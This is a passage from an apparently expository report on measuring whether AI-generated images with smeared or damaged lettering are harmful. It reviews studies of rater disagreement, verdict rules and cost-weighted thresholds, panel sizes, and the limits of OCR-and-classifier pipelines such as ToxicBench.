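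Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a fuller statistical method. They model each label as the result of four influences: the difficulty of the item, the rater's general habits, temporary conditions such as fatigue, and the rater's stable interpretation of that item. They tried the method on a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

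The odds of an error, measured against the consensus label, were nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous. More interestingly, when raters reviewed their own answers two months later, the odds that they would reject one were about a third lower for ambiguous items. They had apparently settled on an interpretation that still made sense to them. The study had only four raters and one task, so it is more a demonstration of the method than a finding about people in general. Chew and colleagues add that a stable pattern of disagreement doesn't prove that several answers are right, since two raters may share a bad habit.

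If the result holds for pictures, a person who reads the swear word on the SHIRTS sign will probably read it again next month. A second test can then show that the objection is stable, but it can't show whether the viewer's eyesight or values are behind it unless it also repeats the question about what the sign says. With both answers from both occasions, the evaluator can sort most cases:

- If the reading and the harm rating both change, the output is probably ambiguous even to that one person.
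- If the reading stays the same but the harm rating changes, the person was careless or has no firm opinion.
- If neither changes, and the person differs from others who have the same reading, they probably hold a different view of the harm.

The second session can't replace the original test, because by then the viewer knows the questions are about harm. A sample of the panel would be enough for this session, and the evaluator should report its results separately.

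Rating habits can also depend on the material. *Who and What?* (2026) describes earlier research in which more conservative raters scored anti-Black statements as less toxic than other raters did, but scored posts in African American English as more toxic, so those raters can't be described as simply strict or lenient. *Who and What?* also notes that research on which features of an item cause disagreement is still largely theoretical, so there is no tested list of picture faults that predicts which images will divide a panel.

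### Adding context or holding a discussion

An evaluator who knows why people disagree may want to reduce the disagreement, and *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes a procedure for choosing between two remedies. Each rater marks a range of acceptable scores for an item instead of a single score. The item's ambiguity score is the average width of these ranges, because unsure people are assumed to mark wide ones. The disagreement score depends on how far the ranges overlap. For each pair of raters, the researchers calculate the share of one rater's range that the other's covers, then subtract the overlap expected by chance. They add up the results for each rater, average these totals across all raters and reverse the sign, so that a higher score means more disagreement.

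Suppose two raters each mark a range for a picture's harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. If one marks 0.1 to 0.3 and the other marks 0.7 to 0.9, the ambiguity score is 0.2, because both ranges are narrow. The disagreement score is also 0.2, because the ranges don't overlap and chance would give an overlap of 0.2. If both raters instead mark 0.1 to 0.9, they are both unsure how harmful the picture is, and the ambiguity score rises to 0.8. Their ranges overlap completely, against a chance overlap of 0.8, so the disagreement score falls to −0.2.

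Items with high ambiguity get more context. Items with high disagreement go to a small group, which discusses the item and writes a guideline for future raters. Chen and Zhang tried both remedies on 50 word pairs, which raters scored for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which raters scored for toxicity. The added context for a word pair was a sentence using each word, and for a comment it was the earlier comment it replied to. New raters scored the items under each condition.

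| Change compared with no remedy | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity after adding context, most ambiguous tenth of items | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement after adding guidelines, most disputed tenth of items | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Disagreement after adding context, all items | +2.06% | +3.54% |

A tenth of 50 items is only five, and items picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other remedy produced no significant improvement on the same items. The increases in disagreement did not reach the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but they are plausible, since people who learn what a comment was about may discover that they disagree about it. The new guidelines that came out of discussion also made raters significantly less certain about the most disputed word pairs, perhaps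 by giving them more to consider.

When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each item only the remedy its scores indicated, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but the drops were again not statistically significant. Matching the remedy to the problem is sensible but only partly tested, and this experiment did not include images.

Giving a panel context about a generated image helps only if real viewers will have that context too. If the evaluator tells the panel that a stain on a shirt is paint, its members may well agree that the picture is harmless, but they will no longer represent people who see the picture without the prompt.

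The ambiguity score can also miss perceptual ambiguity. A viewer who is sure the shirt has blood on it will mark a narrow range near the top of the scale, and a viewer who is sure it has paint on it will mark one near the bottom. The procedure would then class the shirt as a disagreement and have the two viewers discuss values, even though they saw different things. This is likely to happen often with damaged words, because readers tend to settle firmly on one reading. The evaluator still has to ask people what they see before any discussion.

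### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

Raters can be asked whether they find something harmful or whether it breaks a given policy. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that anyone who collects labels should choose deliberately between these questions. Asking for raters' own views surveys opinion, so differences between them are part of the result. When raters apply a policy, the goal is consistent decisions, and differences mean that somebody has misapplied the policy or that it has a gap.

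They tested the effect by having 60 people, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. As before, an agreement score of 0 means the level expected by chance.

| Instructions | Agreement | Average share of matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 0.20 | 73.9% |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 0.78 | 93.7% |
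| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 0.15 | 72.5% |

The detailed guidelines raised agreement. People who received the policy question with only a short definition agreed no better than people who gave their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts, probably because they filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. The high agreement in the group with detailed guidelines shows that people can follow a rule they may not agree with, but not that they or the public think the rule is right.

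All the raters in that experiment could read the posts. With an ambiguous picture, a policy can settle what counts as harmful without settling what the picture shows. If raters perfectly apply a rule that bans visible blood and people in pain but allows paint, dead animals and bad drawings, the share who call the dead deer harmful falls from 50% to 0%. The stained shirt stays at 50%. The twisted face does too, because everyone who sees pain must now call it harmful and everyone who sees a bad drawing must allow it. The variance for the face is still 0.25, but all of it now comes from the difference between the two readings.

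The evaluator can give one group the opinion question and another group the policy question with detailed guidelines. If the second group is still divided, the cause is probably the picture's ambiguity or a gap in the guidelines, and comparing how its members read the picture will show which. Pooling the two groups' answers will give a number that measures neither public opinion nor compliance with the policy.

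Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that asking people only what they see, then having a computer apply the rule, produces different decisions from asking them whether the rule was broken. They wrote mock codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments, each based on three features such as high sugar content. Some participants said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any was. Others read the code and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people in each condition judged each of 2,000 items per code.

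People reported forbidden features more readily than they declared violations. When the researchers applied the rule to the features people reported, they found violations in a larger share of answers than when people judged violations themselves. The difference averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. A difference remained even when the feature group knew what the judgement was for. People who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 features in the four codes less often than the feature group did. They reported features after giving their verdict, so some may have kept their answers consistent with it.

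Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that a judgement about a rule can't be neatly broken down into facts and logic. People may instead be reluctant to say that a rule was broken, and use any vagueness in words such as "large" or "short" to avoid saying so. Either way, some of the 20% who read a swear word on the SHIRTS sign might not call it a violation, even under a policy that bans the word outright, so an evaluator has to ask them.

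### Whether a damaged word offends less

So far, we have assumed that viewers who read the swear word on a smeared sign object to it as often as those who read it in clean type. But the smearing may make the word less offensive even to people who recognise it. If so, the objection rate would depend on how damaged the letters are as well as on which word people read.

The closest physiological evidence comes from *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* (Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce, 2011), in which 24 volunteers read aloud two strong swear words, the polite substitutes "F-word" and "C-word", and two neutral words with similar substitutes ("D-word" for "drum"). Electrodes on the fingers recorded changes in the skin's electrical resistance, which accompany emotional arousal. The swear words produced a larger response than their substitutes, although the volunteers knew which words the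 substitutes stood for. For the neutral words, the substitute made no significant difference.

Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce suggest that people learn to react to the form of a swear word, as they might to a warning bell, and that they react less to a polite substitute because it lacks that form. They remark that people react much less to a clothing brand whose name is a swear word with two letters swapped, but they did not test this. They also concede that they can't rule out another explanation, which is that a polite substitute signals that the speaker doesn't want to offend.

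The two explanations have different implications for a smeared sign. If people react to the sound of the word, a viewer who works out the word and hears it mentally should get nearly the full effect. If they react to its familiar appearance, the smear should weaken the reaction. If politeness is what matters, the smear shouldn't weaken it, since nobody put it there out of consideration for the viewer. The experiment can't show which of these is right, because a substitute is an intact string of letters, saying a swear word in a laboratory differs from noticing one on a shop sign, and a change in skin resistance isn't the same as taking offence.

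An accident can offend people. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce recall that in December 2010 the BBC presenter James Naughtie mispronounced the surname of the minister Jeremy Hunt on live radio, turning it into a swear word. Everyone could tell it was a slip, but some listeners were very offended, while others thought it was funny, and the BBC apologised. Similarly, knowing that a generator has no intentions may calm some viewers, but it won't calm all of them.

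Lafreniere, Moore and Fisher (2022), in *The Power of Profanity*, came closer to testing damaged spelling. They showed 435 people a review of a portable battery that said it charged a phone "damn fast", "d@mn fast" or "darn fast", and asked for ratings from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | damn | d@mn | darn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the reviewer's feelings | 5.15 | 5.10 | 4.91 |
| How fast the battery charges | 5.98 | 5.66 | 5.73 |
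| Attitude to the battery | 5.82 | 5.58 | 5.68 |
| Reader's own arousal | 3.99 | 3.77 | 3.73 |

The censored spelling made the word weaker praise for the battery, but readers thought the reviewer felt just as strongly. Readers' own arousal was slightly lower with "d@mn" and "darn", but the difference was not statistically significant. Lafreniere and colleagues conclude that a word only has to come close to breaking a taboo to convey strong feeling. These results concern the battery and its reviewer more than they concern offence. "Damn" is also so mild that there was little offence to remove, and the symbol in "d@mn" tells readers that the writer chose to censor it. A slur is not mild, and blurring one of its letters doesn't tell readers that the writer meant to censor it.

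The evidence therefore gives no good reason to assume that a swear word is less harmful when it is damaged. An evaluator who suspects that it is can test this, but comparing people who read the word on the smeared sign with people who see it in clean type would be misleading. Nearly everyone reads the clean version, while those who read the smeared one may be unusually alert to swearing. A fairer method is to show people the smeared sign first, record what they read and how harmful they find it, and then show them an intact version. The comparison should include only those who read the swear word in the smear. A separate group should rate the intact version twice, to show how much people's answers change when they see the word again.

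Damaging a swear word probably reduces objections more by making the word hard to recognise than by making those who still recognise it less likely to object, even if the second effect is substantial. Suppose 75% of viewers would object to the intact word, but only 60% of those who recognise the damaged word would object to it. That difference reduces objections by a fifth. If only 20% of viewers recognise the damaged word, the loss of recognition alone removes four-fifths of the potential objectors.

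## Turning viewers' answers into a verdict

After viewers answer, an evaluator knows what share of them gave each reading and how many people in each group found the output harmful. The company must still decide whether to release or reject the image. A verdict rule is the stated method for turning the answers into that decision, and reasonable-sounding rules can give opposite verdicts on the same answers.

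### Four rules and three images

Four rules cover most of the options:

- Majority vote: reject the output if more than half of viewers call it harmful.
- Any credible reading: reject it if viewers report a reading that the policy bans, and report it clearly more often than they do on blank controls.
- Cost-weighted threshold: reject it if the share of viewers who call it harmful exceeds a limit, which depends on how costly each kind of mistake is.
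- Most affected group: reject it if more than half of the group with the most at stake call it harmful.

Suppose a company has to judge three images (the numbers here are invented). On a smeared shop sign, 30% of viewers read a mild swear word, and 40% of those object. In a scribble on a wall, 5% of viewers see a severe slur, and 90% of those object. Among the people the slur targets, who make up 5% of the public, 60% see it, and 95% of those object. On a mug, everyone reads "OK BOOMER", a dismissive reply to older people, and 48% of all viewers and 65% of older viewers find it offensive. The company's policy bans swear words and slurs but doesn't mention jokes about age.

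| Output | Viewers who find it harmful | Majority vote | Any credible reading | 10% threshold | Most affected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear word | 12% | Pass | Reject | Reject | No obvious group |
| Slur | 4.5% | Pass | Reject | Pass | Reject (57% object) |
| OK BOOMER | 48% | Pass | Pass | Reject | Reject (65% object) |

No two rules agree on all three images. Majority vote passes all of them because it gives equal weight to needless rejections and missed harms. It can't reject an output unless at least half of viewers see the harmful reading, however vile that reading is. It is also unreliable when opinion is almost evenly split. If 48% of the public object to the mug, a random panel of 25 will reject it about 42% of the time.

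Majority vote remains common in research on image safety. To check the labels behind a safety model, *ShieldCLIP* (2026) had three people judge each of 1,000 generated image-caption pairs and took the majority's answer. A panel of three would reject the slur 0.6% of the time. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) replaced the yes-or-no label with five levels of safety, but still used the raters' most common answer in its check against human opinion.

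The rule of any credible reading assumes that releasing a banned word is so bad that no ordinary harm from rejection could outweigh it. The rule doesn't help with the mug, where the reading is certain but the policy doesn't cover the case. It also depends heavily on what counts as "credible". If one viewer in 200 reports a swear word in any given smudge, a panel of 1,000 will almost certainly produce at least one report. Blank controls help, but if 5% of viewers report a slur in an image and 1% report one in a blank control, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires nearly 300 answers for each.

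To judge by the most affected group, the company must first identify that group, and the earlier arguments for and against each group of viewers apply here too. The people most affected by a mild swear word could be young children, their parents or devout people, and the choice may determine the verdict. The majority still decides within the group, so the scribble would pass if 49% of the slur's targets objected.

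### Deriving the threshold

The cost-weighted rule requires the company to state how bad each mistake is. The standard method comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which recommends choosing whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let p be the chance that a viewer finds the output harmful, R the cost of a wrong rejection, and A the cost of a wrong release. Then

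expected cost of rejecting = (1 − p) × R,

expected cost of releasing = p × A.

Rejecting is cheaper when p × A > (1 − p) × R. Adding p × R to both sides gives p × (R + A) > R, so the company should reject when

p > R ÷ (R + A).

If a wrong rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong release as a loss of 9, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The SHIRTS sign, which 12% of viewers found harmful, would therefore be rejected, because releasing it has an expected loss of 1.08, against 0.88 for rejecting it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes, and the rule becomes a majority vote.

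Rejecting a sign that 88% of viewers find harmless can make sense, just as it can make sense for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example of such a bank, which uses illustrative costs, refusing is worthwhile once the chance of fraud passes about 15% for a $100 payment, but only 4% for a $1,000 payment.

The penalty for a wrong release should likewise depend on what viewers may read in the output. In the table, using a single pair of penalties rejects a mild swear word and passes a severe slur, which few people would want. Setting the release penalty at 4 for the swear word and 49 for the slur changes their thresholds to 20% and 2%, which reverses both verdicts. For an output with several harmful readings, the evaluator can multiply the share of viewers who object to each reading by that reading's penalty and add the results.

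The company has to measure both costs from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known set of loan data whose cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. Redrawing an image likewise costs the same whether or not the rejected image was harmful. If a redraw costs 1 and releasing a harmful image costs 10 in total, A is 9, because rejecting that image would have cost 1 anyway.

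People can agree on a verdict without agreeing on exactly how much weight each mistake deserves. With R at 1, the SHIRTS sign fails the test whenever A is above about 7.3, so someone who gives a wrong release a weight of 8 and someone who gives it 800 would both reject the sign. But no calculation can supply the weights. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the cut-off for filtering "a policy determination" and mention that the creators of one large dataset of online comments set theirs at 50%.

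### New images and finished work

A low threshold makes sense when the image is new and the user can get another in seconds. If we weight a wrong rejection at only 0.1 and a wrong release still at 9, the threshold falls to about 1%. It shouldn't fall to zero, because the replacement may also have faults. Repeated rejections can also make the tool useless for a whole subject, for example when a user can't get any picture for an article on racial justice.

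Removing a finished image, however, may take away hours of a person's work and the audience it had found, and may make them feel accused of putting the word there. If the harm of a wrong removal is rated 9, the same as wrongly leaving the image up, the threshold for removal is 50%. The swear word and the mug would both stay. The slur would too, unless the harm of wrongly leaving it up were rated above about 190.

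Wikipedia faces a similar problem when software looks for vandalism. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) assumed that wrongly flagging an honest edit is worse than missing a bad one, and tried weighting the first error from 1 to 50 times as heavily as the second. At a weight of 50, the formula gives a threshold of 98%. In practice, once the weight exceeded 30, that program had the lowest total penalty when it flagged nothing. A company that weights wrong removals very heavily may likewise find that its evidence is never strong enough to remove anything.

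### What a small panel cannot rule out

The formula requires a value for p, which a small panel may not estimate well. Suppose 30 randomly chosen viewers look at the scribble and none sees a slur. If a share s of the public would see it, the chance that all 30 miss it is (1 − s)³⁰, which falls to 5% when s is 9.5%. So the panel's result would not be especially surprising even if about 10% of the public would see the slur.

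*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have had no complications so far divide 3 by their number of patients to get the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for their complication rate. The same calculation works with the number of viewers when none of them has found an image or word harmful.

| Viewers, none of whom sees the slur | Share of the public who might still see it |
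|---|---|
| 30 | up to 10% |
| 60 | up to 5% |
| 150 | up to 2% |
| 300 | up to 1% |

An evaluator who wants to show that fewer than 2% of viewers would see a slur needs a panel of about 150 people, none of whom report seeing one. If one person does, the evaluator can only show that the share is below about 3%. The result applies only to the population the panel came from, so a panel from the general public can't show what the people targeted by the slur see.

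The expected cost depends on the average of the plausible values of p, so evaluators shouldn't put the upper limit into the cost formula as if it were the best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper limits to be cautious can backfire in later decisions. The average depends on what the evaluator assumed before the test. Suppose everyone who sees the slur would object. If the evaluator starts by treating every percentage as equally likely, the average after 30 blank answers is 3.1%. If the evaluator instead uses another standard assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high percentages, the average is 1.6%. With a threshold of 2%, these two assumptions give opposite verdicts. The evaluator could recruit more viewers or look up how often similar smears have produced a slur in earlier tests.

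### Scoring a model instead of an image

When a company compares how often image generators produce harmful images, a single percentage for each generator is misleading because some images are ambiguous. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, of which 40 are clearly harmful, 60 are ambiguous and 900 are clearly harmless. The harmful share is 4% if every ambiguous image counts as harmless and 10% if every one counts as harmful. The evaluator should report "4% to 10% harmful, with 6% ambiguous".

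Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, propose this kind of range for tests in which some items have more than one right answer. Their example is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" An American may take it as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers football fan, while a Dutch reader may recognise a slur from the Second World War. A test that accepts only one answer would mark the other wrong.

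They show that an evaluator who knows which items are ambiguous gets a much narrower range than one who knows only how many there are. Suppose a majority vote labelled 55 of the 1,000 images harmful. If the evaluator knows only that 60 images are ambiguous, those 60 could include all 55 of the harmful ones or none of them, so the range would be 0% to 11.5%.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest finding the ambiguous items by sorting them by how much raters agree and choosing a cut-off. That method needs an exception for harmful images. More than 95% of viewers agree that the scribble is harmless, so a cut-off would probably class it as clearly harmless. An evaluator can avoid this by counting as ambiguous any output that can credibly be read as a severe slur, however much viewers agree. It also helps to state how many of the 60 divide viewers over what they see and how many over whether it is harmful.

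The range from 4% to 10% doesn't include sampling error. Another 1,000 images from the same generator would give slightly different counts, and allowing for that widens the range to about 3% to 12%. The company also can't always rank two generators by their ranges. A rival that scores 5% to 6% is worse if ambiguous images pass and better if they fail, so the company has to choose its verdict rule before it can choose a generator.

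The number of raters also matters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* notes that evaluations typically collect three to five ratings per item. In its simulations with a set of 350 chatbot conversations, the smallest tests that reliably distinguished a good model from a deliberately worsened one used 40 or 100 ratings per conversation, depending on the measure. For a set of social media comments, one rating per item was often enough. Evaluators can't assume that five ratings are enough, and a pilot study on their own images would guide them better than either result.

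### Keeping the full spread of ratings

Some researchers now keep every rating instead of reducing the ratings to one label. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). They used a search program to select a varied set with many borderline cases from 62,612 requests they had generated.

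They then tested how well AI models could predict each person's ratings. They gave a model 100 of the requests with that person's ratings and had it predict the ratings of the other 50. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error in points on the 100-point scale.

| What GPT-4.1 saw first | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 |
| The group's average ratings | 25.4 |
| The person's own ratings | 19.6 |

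Predictions based on a person's own ratings had about 23% less error than predictions based on the averages. Random guessing would have missed by 38.6 points. Some gain was to be expected, since a single prediction can't match people who rate differently. The remaining error of nearly 20 points is still large, and the method needs 100 ratings from each person. The raters also read typed requests, so *PluriHarms* measures disagreement about harm and includes nothing like the smeared sign.

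Predicting from demographics is cheaper but works less well for individuals. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told language models about each rater's background and asked whether that person would find a text offensive. For models without extra training, this information barely changed accuracy from 58.7%, averaged over the "yes" and "no" cases. But when the predictions were pooled to estimate the share of all raters who would be offended, it reduced the typical error from roughly 44 percentage points to 36. Pooling largely cancels out individual quirks but keeps small differences between groups. The remaining error is still far too large for these predictions to replace a panel when judging one disputed image.

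Predictions of individual raters' labels can also be used to estimate the spread of labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with separate tasks for predicting the spread and predicting each rater's label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) predicted individual raters' labels, pooled the predictions, and got competitive estimates of the spread.

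Keeping the spread of raters' labels doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used posts that three people had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. A model trained on the majority labels was right about 80% of the posts the raters agreed on and 58% of those they disagreed on. Training on the spread of labels made no significant difference. A third model, which predicted 106 raters' labels separately and averaged the results, was right about 55% of the disputed posts. However, when this third model was wrong about posts that had divided raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence was 50%, compared with 71% for the majority-trained model.

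Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the fix has to come earlier, for instance by giving raters a graded scale of harm. They may be right, but their test can't show that the spread of raters' answers is useless, because it scores an answer about a disputed post as correct only if it matches the majority. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) argues that the majority label isn't a valid reference point when raters disagree. The drop in confidence is probably the more useful result, since a model can pass a disputed post to a person when its confidence is low.

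### Why a spread of opinion is not a decision

The main objection to this research is that a company must either release a mug or not, even when only 52% of viewers agree about it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that representing people's differences doesn't settle what a system should do about them. Possible rules include weighting people by population, weighting groups equally and protecting whoever is worst off, and each reflects different priorities. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) adds that a shared safety policy can't preserve every disagreement indefinitely, and asks whether the communities it affects have a say in how the company combines their answers.

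*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) offers a practical way to turn differing opinions into one verdict. The person responsible for the decision openly chooses the makeup of a jury, for example by giving six of twelve seats to people with a certain background. A model predicts how individual raters would judge the item, repeatedly fills the seats with raters who fit the chosen makeup, and combines their predicted answers into a verdict. Anyone can see whose opinions produced it.

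Choosing a jury doesn't remove the need to choose a threshold. For the scribble, 57% of the slur's targets object, compared with about 1.7% of everyone else. If six of a jury's twelve seats were reserved for the targets, an average of 29% of the jury would object, which is well above a 10% threshold but short of a majority. The targets would need eleven seats to push the average above 50%.

The objection is therefore a good reason to adopt a verdict rule, but not to throw away the ratings. If the company had stored only the majority's verdicts on the three images, it would have three passes and no way to work out what any other rule would have decided. With the full answers, it can apply a new rule to old cases whenever its policy changes. It should still commit to a rule before seeing the answers, so that it can't pick the rule that gives the verdict it wants.

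## Using software to read and judge generated images

A company that generates millions of images can't show each one to a panel, so software has to do most of the checking. Companies usually check lettering by first converting it into text with optical character recognition (OCR). A classifier then scores the text for offensiveness, and the company blocks the image if the score is too high.

The classifier passes the SHIRTS sign if the OCR program outputs SHIRTS, but rejects it if the program skips the blur and outputs a plainly spelled swear word. Either way, the transcript doesn't show that 70% of viewers read one word, 20% read the other and 10% see no word.

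### The ToxicBench results

ToxicBench, a benchmark published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, tests this pipeline on images that are supposed to contain offensive words. Its prompts combine 218 templates, such as a little panda holding a sign, with 437 offensive words (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*). EasyOCR, a free OCR program, transcribes the text in each generated image, and the Detoxify classifier scores the transcript.

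The table shows the share of images that this pipeline flagged and the share flagged by a filter designed to detect explicit scenes rather than words.

| Generator | OCR and text classifier | Stable Diffusion's scene filter |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.83% | 46.45% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 76.43% | 33.18% |
| Infinity | 64.78% | 31.23% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 60.64% | 34.32% |
| SDXL | 49.66% | 27.45% |

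The figures for Infinity appear only in a 2025 preprint, and the rest are the same in the preprint and the published paper. All five generators were leading models of 2023 or 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about the best generators of late 2026.

The word list makes the classifier look better than it is. In the preprint, Kumar and colleagues started with 2,954 slurs and kept only the 437 that Detoxify scored above 0.9 out of 1. Detoxify therefore recognised every word in the prompts, so the shortfall in the table must come from badly drawn letters or OCR errors. A company's classifier would also encounter words like the ones removed, including slurs it doesn't recognise.

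A text classifier also cannot use the picture around a word to interpret it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "penetrating", which is ordinary in an image about computer security but may suggest sex in another setting.

### What an unflagged image means

An unflagged image may contain a slur that anyone can read or a scribble that nobody can, so the pipeline did not necessarily miss half of SDXL's offensive images. The slur should be rejected, while the scribble is ugly but not offensive. The preprint calls the 9% of FLUX images that escaped detection "potentially harmful". The published version drops "potentially", although the percentages are the same.

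Kumar and colleagues print several Stable Diffusion 3 images that Detoxify scored below 0.1 even though a person can still recognise the offensive word. These examples show that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

They also ran a user study in which participants marked images as safe or unsafe. Before the researchers applied a fix to the generators, participants marked 78.67% of the images from offensive prompts as unsafe. The paper doesn't break this result down by generator or by whether the software had flagged the image. Some of those who answered "safe" may also have read the word and not minded it. For harmless words, participants instead said whether the text was readable, and 83.43% of it was. If offensive words were rendered about equally well, people too would have been unable to read roughly one in six.

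So the unflagged images probably include both kinds, in unknown proportions. If every flagged SDXL image was legible, the share of all SDXL images with a legible offensive word could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Showing people a random sample of 100 unflagged images would narrow that range a lot. If they could read the word in 40 of them, the overall share would be about 70%, with a margin of error of five points.

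EasyOCR may also have caused some of the misses. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 OCR programs and vision-language models on 175 typewritten pages from Uruguay's dictatorship, scanned from poor microfilm. EasyOCR did worst, getting 20.7% of characters wrong on the median page. Another conventional program, docTR, got 5.7% wrong, and the best vision-language model got 1.7% wrong. Generated signs differ from Spanish microfilm, but a better program might well have flagged more of the same images.

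*TextPecker* (2026) reports that OCR programs and vision-language models often ignore badly blurred or distorted text in generated images. An empty transcript can therefore mean either that an image has no lettering or that its lettering was too damaged for the program to read, and viewers are most likely to disagree about damaged lettering. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) shows harmful images that got past every moderation system it tested, and suggests that misspelled or distorted text may hide part of an image's meaning from such systems.

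### Why edit distance doesn't measure harm

Researchers often score generated lettering by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. BREED is one edit from BREAD because changing the second E to an A turns one into the other.

Plain edit distance works badly when a generator adds text that nobody requested. If the prompt asks for BREAD and the transcript is THE DAILY BREED, the distance is 11, ten of which come from the extra words and spaces. ToxicBench therefore uses an n-gram version:

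distance(w, T) = the smallest LD(w, g) for any g in T.

Here w is the requested word or phrase, T is the transcript, LD is the ordinary edit distance, and g is any run of adjacent tokens (roughly, words) in the transcript. If w has n tokens, the runs are from one to n + 1 tokens long. For BREAD, the program checks every word and every adjacent pair, finds BREED, and gives a distance of 1.

This is a sensible way to measure whether a generator wrote what the user asked for. ToxicBench uses it to test safety training, which should move the lettering away from the requested text when that text is offensive and leave harmless text intact. The distance doesn't measure harm, as four cases with a distance of exactly 1 show.

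| Requested word | Word in the image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SHIRTS | SKIRTS | Harmless mistake |
| SHIRTS | SHIRTS without its R | Harmless request, offensive result |
| A slur | The slur with one malformed letter | Still legible and offensive |
| The swear word | SHIPS | Offensive request, harmless result |

The n-gram version also does not detect unrequested words. If a generator writes BREAD perfectly and puts a slur beside it, the distance is 0, because the program keeps only the closest match. In a case like the Firefly complaint, where the user had asked for no lettering, the program has no requested word to compare with.

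In ToxicBench's results, n-gram distance from the offensive words is only loosely related to detection. Before the safety training, the average distance was nearly the same for Stable Diffusion 3 (1.84) and DeepFloyd IF (1.85), but the pipeline flagged 76% of one generator's images and 61% of the other's. The training raised the average distance to between 5.5 and 7.8 edits for the three generators that received it, but people in the user study still marked about 27% of the images from offensive prompts as unsafe.

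*TextPecker* notes that some developers have used edit distance from the prompt as a reward when training generators. Such a reward penalises the swear word no more than it penalises SKIRTS.

Measuring the distance to the nearest banned word instead would catch the slur with one bad letter. But SHIRTS is only one edit from the swear word, so a limit of one edit would also flag every correctly printed SHIRTS sign. The method is useful for suggesting readings to test on people, but a company shouldn't use it to reject images automatically.

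### Models that correct or invent words

A vision-language model can do both of the pipeline's jobs. It receives the whole image, so it can use the setting as well as the letters, and Gardella and colleagues found that such models transcribed most of the damaged pages more accurately than conventional OCR. But these models rely on what they have learned about language, so they can output a likely word instead of the printed one.

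In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited a MOTEL sign to say MMOTEL and a PULL sign to say PULLa, but the models they tried still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". Earlier benchmarks consisted mostly of clear, meaningful text that a model could partly guess, so the researchers assembled 1,730 test items, many with incomplete words, isolated numbers or strings that aren't words.

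In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with printed documents. They scrambled some words, replaced letters in others with random or similar-looking ones, and ran the pages through 15 systems. Conventional OCR never changed a scrambled word back to the original. Most of the vision-language models sometimes did, though Gemini 3 Flash never did.

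In a separate test, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to transcribe it. When the word contained look-alike letters, the model copied it exactly 62.8% of the time and restored the original word 6.0% of the time. Most of its other answers were close misreadings. When the word was scrambled, the model restored 8% to 10% of words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. These rates are rough because there were only about 70 words of each short length. Still, many swear words and slurs are short, so a model is more likely to alter them.

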